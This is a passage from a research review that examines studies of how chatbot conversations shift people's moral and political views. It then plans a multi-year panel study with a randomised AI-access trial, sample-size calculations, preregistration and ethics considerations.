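|---|---|---|---|
| Rule score, rule-based model | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule score, utilitarian model | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
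| Difference in change | | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Utilitarian score, utilitarian model | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Utilitarian score, rule-based model | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Difference in change | | 1.00 | 0.83 |

These are large effects. Retention was about 57% for the rule score and 83% for the utilitarian score. Lyu and colleagues mainly compare each group with its own starting point, which gives 72% for the rule score. The 57% figure is safer because the other group's rule score also rose a little between the last two waves. Perhaps this happened because people were answering the same dilemmas for the third time.

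The first study had no group without AI, but a second study, with 274 Americans, included one. Each model again raised the score for its own philosophy, by a little over 0.6 units compared with people who judged the dilemmas alone. Together, the two studies make repeated testing and outside events unlikely explanations for the changes.

Memory is a more serious problem. The researchers measured participants' morality using the same dilemmas that participants had discussed with the model. Two weeks later, someone might remember that the model had objected to a particular killing and reject it again, without becoming more attached to rules in general. Lyu and colleagues regard two weeks as long enough to limit such memories and conclude that people internalised the arguments. Using new dilemmas in the last wave would have tested this conclusion. The study also differs from ordinary use because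 assistants rarely argue from one philosophy through 20 dilemmas in a row.

In the second study, Lyu and colleagues then asked people about 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and gun restrictions. They report that the rule-based model reduced support for 10 of them by raising people's rule scores, and that the reductions across all 11 ranged from 0.20 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian model had no such effect.

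The researchers calculated these reductions by multiplying the model's effect on rule scores by the link between rule scores and policy views. They assigned the models at random, so the first number is an effect of the AI, but the second is only a correlation. Religious people, for example, may have higher rule scores and also oppose abortion, without one causing the other. The product can be negative even if people who talked to the rule-based model supported a policy just as much as the control group. Directly comparing the groups' average support would be better evidence.

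### A moral shift that seemed to grow

Persuasive effects usually fade, so an effect that grows would be important. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Teng and colleagues, reports such an effect among 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot tried to change their judgement of four of the acts and chatted about neutral subjects, such as cats and dogs, after they rated the other four. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

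The researchers calculated how far ratings moved as a proportion of the first rating. This index averaged 0.087 straight after the persuasive conversations and 0.158 two weeks later. But the index for the neutral conversations also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the gap between them grew only from 0.107 to 0.128. Chance could easily produce that increase in such a small sample. When the researchers compared the immediate and later ratings directly, they found no significant change in either direction of persuasion.

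These figures exclude two people with extreme values, one in each condition. At two weeks, the difference between the conditions was only just significant (p = 0.043), so its significance could easily depend on whether those two people are included.

The chatbot's instructions create a larger problem. The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant rated an act above 5 and for strictness if she rated it below 5, so it almost always pushed people towards the middle. Regression to the mean would move their ratings in the same direction anyway. The persuasive version of the index counts any move towards the middle as positive, while the neutral version counts only increases.

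Suppose a person usually rates one act 7 and another 4, but the first time she is asked, she rates them 8 and 3. Two weeks later she gives her usual ratings, though nobody has persuaded her of anything. The persuasive index would average 0.23 for these acts (1/8 and 1/3), and the neutral index would average 0.10 (−1/8 and 1/3).

Teng and colleagues tested for regression to the mean by dividing the neutral conversations according to whether the first rating was above or below 5. Ratings in both groups barely changed in the first five minutes, whereas ratings after persuasion changed noticeably. This is evidence that persuasion had a real immediate effect, although people who had just discussed an act had more reason to reconsider it than people who had discussed pets. A neutral conversation about the same act would have been a better control.

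Over the next two weeks, ratings of undiscussed acts that people had first rated above 5 fell towards the middle, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed where they were. The researchers take this as evidence that persuasion lasted. But compared with undiscussed acts that had similar starting ratings, the chatbot's push towards leniency had less effect after two weeks than at first.

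### Better with AI, worse without it

AI could also change how well people judge claims for themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, held three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The researchers recruited 105 people in the US and UK and analysed 67, after 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month-long study of repeated conversations with AI, had better retention, with 79% of participants completing every time point.

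Accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher after the conversations than before. This partly reflects the design, because the researchers had removed the news items their chatbot classified wrongly, so a participant who always deferred to it would have scored 100%.

More worryingly, participants' accuracy on new items straight after using the chatbot was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline came from failing to recognise fakes. Rani and colleagues suggest that participants had come to depend on AI, and note that they agreed with the chatbot more often as the weeks passed.

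But nobody did the same task for four weeks without AI, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants may have become bored, or tired at the end of 40-minute sessions. If the sessions used different news items, the later fakes may also have been harder to spot. The analysis adjusted for differences between people but not between items.

Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, is a better guide to lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4, but chance could explain this. The decline in accuracy just after people used AI was 8.5 points larger. If the errors in the two declines are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 6 points, so the study can't establish that accuracy really fell further after AI use. The firmer finding is that unaided judgement did not detectably improve over three sessions, even though 18 of the 67 participants grew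 more confident that the AI was teaching them.

### The studies compared

| Study | People and comparison | Last measured | Main result | What else could explain or limit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | 1,912; AI summaries or Wikipedia | Straight after | 0.14 SD more liberal | Wikipedia's own slant; little-known events |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 1,147; chatbot or search | Same session | No detectable difference in knowledge | Claims chosen by the researchers |
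| Rathje and colleagues | 3,285; agreeable chatbot, critical chatbot or chat about pets | Straight after | Agreement raised extremity and certainty | Chatbots instructed to agree |
| Cheng and colleagues | 800 in live chats; agreeable or non-agreeable model | Straight after | 1.04 points more in the right | Non-agreeable model may have lowered scores |
| Sevi and Mekik | 1,293 in both waves; strengthening, weakening or neutral chat | 10–21 days | Confidence about 4 points lower | Dropout; little room for confidence to rise |
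| Lyu and colleagues, first study | 124; two opposed models | 2 weeks | Groups' changes differed by 0.50 and 0.83 SD | Memory of the same dilemmas |
| Teng and colleagues | 53, of whom 47 returned; neutral chat | 2 weeks | Gap in index of 0.128 | Regression to the mean |
| Rani and colleagues | 67; no group without AI | 4 weeks | Unaided accuracy 15.3 points lower | Boredom, fatigue or harder items |

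### Reinforcement or a shared push

Researchers disagree about how large such effects would be across a whole population. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns. They expect that most people will still consume little political news and that durably changing public opinion on a large scale will remain difficult. Survey answers support the first point. In May 2026, according to Caucus AI, 15% of US voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% who expected to use news articles. The fading effects of persuasive conversations and the small effect of covert arguments in the eight-week trial support the point about public opinion.

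Karell sees more reason for concern. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, he calls the effects of the history summaries modest but says they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. He told Dolan that more research is needed to find out whether they do.

Both sides could be right about the size of the effect and still disagree about whether it matters. Suppose that 15% of voters rely on assistants with the same slant, and that this shifts each of those voters' views by 0.14 standard deviations (SD). The average view among all voters then shifts by 0.021 SD, which is less than the typical chance difference between two surveys of 3,000 people. But if views follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint of an issue, about 0.8% of all voters change sides, which could decide a close referendum. If only 39% of the effect remains on polling day, the share who change sides is about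 0.3%.

The argument for a shared push holds only if the biases point in the same direction and differ from those of the sources AI replaces. The evidence on the second condition is mixed. GPT-4o left readers with views further to the left than Wikipedia did, but the effects of chatbots and search engines did not detectably differ. It also matters whether users notice a slant. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling people that the model was biased made it less persuasive. Public accusations of bias could therefore limit AI's influence, although in this study they also made ChatGPT less effective at correcting a mistake.

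Reinforcement could also be harmful, because people who grow surer of opposing views may find it harder to compromise. Nyhan and colleagues also expect larger effects where governments control AI development and can build their preferred accounts of events into the technology. This is similar to the concern about shared bias, because citizens who all use the same state-approved assistant would be pushed the same way.

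## Planning a study of several years

Even the eight-week experiment with hidden arguments was far too short to show whether a small slant adds up over years of use. A researcher starting in 2027 could get much closer to an answer with a three-year panel that includes a randomised trial.

### A panel with a trial inside it

She begins with a probability sample, in which chance decides who gets an invitation, and recruits a set number of people from each range of birth years. Online adverts would be cheaper, but they would probably bring in too many AI users. GESIS, a German social science institute, found in 2023 data that people who joined a study through Meta used ChatGPT more often than people who came from an established national survey. The two groups differed less in their attitudes to AI.

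All panel members answer a survey in months 0 and 3. In month 6, the researcher selects those who rarely or never use an assistant and would accept being assigned to either group, and gives a random half of them a subscription and lessons for 18 months. She surveys the whole panel in months 12, 18 and 24. The subscriptions then end, and she follows up 1, 6 and 12 months later. New members join every year. Members who agree also share records of their AI use. Every week, software asks the main assistants the survey's political and moral questions.

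| Part of the study | Rival explanation it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample by birth year | Volunteers are unusual, and users are younger than non-users | Many people refuse |
| New members every year | Repeated questioning or dropout changed the results | New members may differ in other ways |
| Random offer of an assistant | Selection, ageing and events | People ignore the offer, or influence their friends in the control group |
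| Usage records | People misremember how much they use AI | People who share records may be unusual |
| Record of assistants' answers | Views moved for reasons unrelated to the answers | Personalised answers may differ from the recorded ones |
| Follow-ups after the subscription | The change was only temporary | Some people keep using AI |

The trial includes lessons because price is probably not the main obstacle to using chatbots. In a February 2026 survey of Americans who don't use them, 29% said a major reason was not knowing how, 45% distrust of their accuracy, and 54% worry about personal information (Pew Research Center, 2026). Lessons could help people who don't know how to use chatbots, but asking participants to share their conversations might make the worry about personal information worse. The researcher should therefore let people join the trial without sharing them.

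Adding new members lets researchers check whether being in the panel has changed people. If long-standing members aged 30 are 0.04 SD to the left of new members aged 30, either the surveys have shifted their views or the people who dropped out were further right than those who stayed. Adding new 18-year-olds also means the panel always includes people who have just reached adulthood.

Regular users can't take part in the trial, but they stay in the panel because AI may influence them most. To estimate the effect on them, the researcher has to compare their changes with those of non-users and assume parallel trends. She can check this method by applying it to the trial's participants, ignoring who won the subscription, and comparing the result with the randomised estimate. If the method gives 0.09 SD and the randomised comparison gives 0.05 SD, selection has probably inflated her estimate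 for regular users too.

### How many people it takes

For two equal groups, the number of people still in the study at the end has to be:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × unexplained variance ÷ effect²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The unexplained variance is the share of the variation in final views that people's earlier answers don't predict. It was about 0.2 in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, who had up to six earlier measures of each person's view. (With two groups of similar size, it is roughly the squared standard error times the number of people, divided by four: 0.018² × 2,566 ÷ 4 = 0.21.)

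Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD then takes about 1,250 people per group if everyone follows their assignment. If the offer changes AI use for only 30% of people, the effect of assignment falls to 0.015 SD and the study needs about 14,000 people per group, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

Dropout increases the number of people a study needs, and so does testing several outcomes, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 5% significance threshold, ten unrelated outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of outcomes, which requires 21% more people for two outcomes and 70% more for ten.

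| People per group | Offer changes use for everyone | For 50% | For 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed at the end | 1,250 | 5,000 | 14,000 |
| Recruited, if 30% drop out | 1,800 | 7,200 | 19,900 |
| Also testing two main outcomes | 2,200 | 8,700 | 24,100 |
| Testing ten instead of two | 3,000 | 12,200 | 33,800 |
| Two outcomes, unexplained variance of 0.5 | 5,400 | 21,700 | 60,400 |

The last row may be the most realistic, because earlier answers predict views eight weeks later much better than views two years later. If a single earlier answer has a correlation of 0.7 with later views, about half of the variation in those views is unexplained. More surveys before the trial would help reduce that share.

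Samples this large are hard to recruit. Velez and colleagues sent 4.97 million emails to end up with 3,160 participants. At that rate, a trial with 28,000 participants would require about 44 million emails. Spending money on better lessons may help more than spending it on recruiting. If better lessons raised the share of people whose use changes from 30% to 50%, the trial would need 64% fewer participants.

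A trial that recruited 5,000 people in total would cost less. With 30% dropout, two main outcomes, an unexplained variance of 0.2 and an offer that changes AI use for half of the participants, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on users of about 0.09 SD. Such a trial would be useful, but if it detected no effect, an effect of 0.05 SD would still be quite possible.

### What to decide before the results come in

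Researchers often preregister a study, meaning they publicly file their plan before they see the results. Even careful plans leave gaps, and Velez and colleagues list six departures from theirs. For example, they hadn't specified how to convert answers on a five-point scale into votes for and against basic income. They also ran one check about eleven hours after the last survey they ran had opened, when they had already seen preliminary results. Because they cancelled the planned final survey, they could not estimate how long either kind of persuasion lasted.

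In a three-year study there is more time for plans to change, so the researcher should register at least these decisions:

- The two main outcomes are movement towards the side that the recorded answers favoured, averaged over ten issues, and change in extremity. All other outcomes are secondary.
- The main comparison is between the groups as assigned, at month 24.
- The smallest effect on users that would matter is 0.05 SD.
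- A user is someone who has talked to an assistant in at least three of the past four weeks. Reading AI summaries in search results doesn't count, but a second analysis includes it.
- People who score the slant of the recorded answers do not see the survey results.
- All three follow-ups take place, whatever the result at month 24.
- If a company withdraws or replaces an assistant, participants move to its successor and stay in their original group.

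Scoring views by whether they move toward the assistants' recorded slant on each issue keeps opposite political shifts from cancelling out. If the assistants lean left on housing and right on policing, users' shifts toward both positions would offset each other on a left–right scale but add up on this one. An assistant that agrees with each user could make views more extreme without changing this measure, so extremity is the other main outcome.

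### Telling an AI effect from its rivals

| | Points to an AI effect | Points against it | Leaves the matter open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | People randomly given longer access move further | Longer access makes no difference, within a narrow margin | People who choose to use AI more move further |
| Timing | The gap opens after the offer | The gap was already growing | The gap appears at the first survey after both the offer and an election |
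| Match with the recorded slant | Views move most where answers lean most, and turn when the answers turn | Views move equally on issues where the answers don't lean | The answers lean the same way as the news |
| Outcomes AI should not affect | These don't move | These move as much as political views | The estimates are too imprecise to tell |

Comparing longer and shorter AI use is convincing only if the length of use is assigned at random. The researcher could end a random half of the subscriptions after nine months instead of 18. Both groups would have accepted the same offer, so a difference between them at month 24 could not come from one group having wanted AI more. It could still come from how recently people had used the assistant, and the follow-ups would help to separate that from the effect of longer use.

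A match between users' shifts and the assistant's recorded slant is harder to explain by other causes. Suppose the assistant's answers lean left on 12 issues and right on eight. If users are drifting left for another reason, perhaps because many have moved to big cities, they should move left on most of the 20. If the assistant is responsible, they should move left on the 12 and right on the eight. But 20 issues are not many. The assistant's slant may also follow the newspapers it learned from, and those newspapers could shift users' views in the same pattern. Comparing the randomly assigned groups deals with most of that problem, because they had the same newspapers available.

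The researcher needs questions about outcomes that AI should not affect, which users answer in the same surveys and the same mood as the questions about their political and moral views. For example, members of LISS, a Dutch panel, rate their confidence in shops they visit in person. If people with the subscription become more confident in local shops by the same amount as their views on taxes change, the cause is more likely to be a change in how they answer questions, or in who is still answering, than their use of AI.

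A result close to zero counts against an AI effect only if it is precise. If the offer changes use for half of the participants, an estimated assignment effect of 0.005 SD with a margin of error of 0.015 SD rules out effects above 0.04 SD on the participants whose use changed. With a margin of 0.05 SD, effects of up to 0.11 SD remain possible.

### Existing panels

Adding questions about AI use to a panel that has already recorded people's views would save years. *The Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)* (Gnambs, Griese and Zinn, 2025) reports that large socio-economic panels have rarely included such questions, and presents a short set developed for them.

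The LISS panel is one of the best candidates for a study of several years. *Politics and Values Wave 18* (Elshout, 2026) documents the latest round. The panel's organisers selected 5,794 people aged 16 and over, and about 82% answered each part. Participants placed themselves on a left-right scale and on scales about euthanasia, income differences, immigration and European unification. They also answered dozens of questions about family and work. The options for how they follow the news included podcasts and social media but not AI, which they could report only under "other".

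Other LISS surveys do cover AI. *AlgoSoc AI Opinion Monitor* (Votta and de León) describes five waves between March 2024 and May 2026, with about 4,000 people in each, on algorithms in health, justice and the media. *AlgoSoc Longitudinal Effects panel* (de León, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan for six waves. *AI chatbots for health related questions* (Krahmer, 2026) reports on a September 2025 survey in which 1,417 people who had completed the third wave also said whether they had ever used an AI chatbot.

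The LISS datasets identify each member by an encrypted number, so a researcher could link those 1,417 answers to the same people's political views over many years. But if half of them had used a chatbot, the smallest difference she could reliably detect would be about 0.07 SD, even with an unexplained variance of 0.2. A single yes-or-no answer also doesn't show when someone started using chatbots, and selection bias would remain. She could fill some of these gaps by collecting new data, since Centerdata's *LISS panel* offers researchers paid access to the full panel, a random sample or a particular group, for both surveys and experiments.

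In the US, Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel has the most detailed questions on chatbots, covering how often people use them, which ones and what for. In July 2023, early 2024 and early 2025, Pew also asked members whether they had ever used ChatGPT. Someone who answered "no" in 2024 and "yes" in 2025 probably started in between, so a researcher could estimate roughly when members who took part in several rounds began using it. NORC, the research organisation that runs the General Social Survey, has another US panel, AmeriSpeak. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) uses AmeriSpeak members' answers about AI use from April, August and November 2025.

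The General Social Survey itself is much less useful. NORC's *Quick Guide to Variables in the 2024 GSS Cross-section* lists many long-running questions on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty, but the names of its three AI items (AIDRIVE, AIMED and AIWORRY) don't suggest that they measure chatbot use. The survey is also a repeated cross-section, with a new sample each round, although 1,065 people from the 2024 sample answered a follow-up in 2025, mostly on other subjects.

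Changes in how the survey is conducted also make its trends harder to interpret. It interviewed people face to face until 2018, moved online in 2021 because of the pandemic, and has mixed several methods since 2022. NORC's *What's New in 2024* warns that departures from earlier trends in 2021, 2022 and 2024 may come from these changes. A researcher looking for a change in opinion trends after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could easily find one that the new methods had created.

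Understanding Society, a British panel that began in 2009 with around 40,000 households, is one of the few large enough for the bigger samples in the table. Researchers could first ask new questions in its separate Innovation Panel, which includes experiments, as *Understanding Society Innovation Panel Wave 17* (2026) describes.

Any of these panels would have to keep participants for years. IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, the last questionnaire in a six-wave study of AI use, promised a $10 bonus to people who completed every wave. But the questionnaire was sent to people who had taken part in the previous five waves. A long study should also invite back people who missed a wave, because they can still report their views at the end.

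### Access to conversations

Researchers running a panel need access to some participants' conversations, though not everyone's, to tell who discussed the survey's issues with an AI. AI companies hold the most complete records, but Metaxa and Engler argue from two decades of research on social media that researchers can't rely on companies to provide data, because independent findings may bring the companies public criticism. Anthropic publishes summaries of what people ask Claude, but researchers can't link a summary to one person's survey answers.

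The public collections Zu used, WildChat and ShareChat, also don't follow a known sample of people or include surveys of their views. WildChat's creators offered a chatbot online, asked users twice for consent, and released the conversations with times and approximate locations. ShareChat contains conversations with five assistants that users chose to make available through a link, and few people would share one that embarrassed them.

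The researcher could therefore ask panel members to donate their histories, or provide the subscription through her own platform, as Velez and colleagues did. Her platform would record every conversation on it but miss those people have elsewhere. A company could also count consenting members' conversations by subject and share only the counts. This protects privacy better, but the researcher would need a three-year contract that gives the company no say over what she publishes.

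### Consent and altered answers

The most powerful experiment would secretly alter an assistant's answers about politics for several years. It would also be the hardest to justify, because the more it shifted people's views, the more people would hold views that a researcher had chosen for them.

Velez and colleagues warned participants about possible persuasion and gave the assistant only a mild instruction on one policy. Review boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt, and a monitoring system alerted the researchers to sensitive or unsafe conversations. Giving people slanted answers on many subjects for several years, including through an election, would raise more serious ethical concerns, and a general warning at the start would hardly amount to informed consent.

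Hiding an assistant's slant from participants also makes it hard to measure how long the effect lasts. If the researcher reveals the slant when the experiment ends, participants may correct their views, and the follow-ups will no longer show how fast the effect fades, but waiting another year means knowingly leaving them misled. Offering an ordinary assistant avoids this dilemma because the researcher has no slant to reveal. She can also compare assistants by giving each participant one of several products they could have chosen themselves.

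Asking a control group to stay off AI for three years could harm people's work or studies, so researchers should let them use whatever AI they like and accept a smaller difference between the groups. Donated conversations often contain details about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part, so software should remove names before anyone reads the text. Participants should be able to delete conversations or withdraw at any time.

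### Offering AI to whole towns

To measure spillover between neighbours, researchers can choose at random first which towns receive offers and then which residents of those towns get one. The spillover shows up in residents of those towns who get no offer.

| | No offers in town | Offers in town |
|---|---|---|
| Resident receives an offer | | 0.035 SD |
| Resident receives no offer | 0 | 0.010 SD |

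Compared with residents of towns without offers, people with an offer have moved 0.035 SD, and their neighbours without one have moved 0.010 SD. Comparing the two groups within the same towns gives a difference of 0.025 SD, which understates how far people with an offer have moved. Researchers could also make offers to a quarter of residents in some towns and three-quarters in others, to test whether spillover grows as more people use AI.

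Because people in the same town resemble one another, the sample has to grow by this factor:

1 + (people surveyed per town − 1) × share of unexplained variance between towns

With 100 people per town and a share of 1%, the factor is about two. Detecting even a spillover of 0.02 SD, twice the one in the table, would take about 15,600 people per group still taking part at the end of the study, or more than 300 towns in total. Researchers also can't ask every resident for consent to be influenced by a neighbour. A study in schools or workplaces would cost less, since their members talk to each other more and the spillover may be larger.

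### The cost of waiting

In February 2026, 51% of US adults did not use chatbots. Of those, only 20% told Pew Research Center they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year, or about one adult in ten. If these are the people who would accept the offer, the researcher has to screen about 49,000 adults to find 5,000 participants. If by 2029 only 30% of adults are non-users and 10% of those are open to starting, she would have to screen about 167,000.

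She could widen the search to include the 15% of adults who use chatbots less than several times a week. This would cut the number of people to screen in 2026 to about 20,000, but the subscription would change these adults' AI use less.

The remaining non-users also tend to be old. DSIT, the UK government's technology department, reports that 59% of adults used generative AI in a three-month period in 2025/26, but only 8% of those aged 85 or over did. Even a perfect trial of non-users would therefore reveal little about 20-year-olds.

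The surveys in months 0 and 3 and the weekly record of assistants' answers are the most urgent parts, because nobody can collect them later. A researcher who can fund only these in 2027 could still add the trial in 2028.
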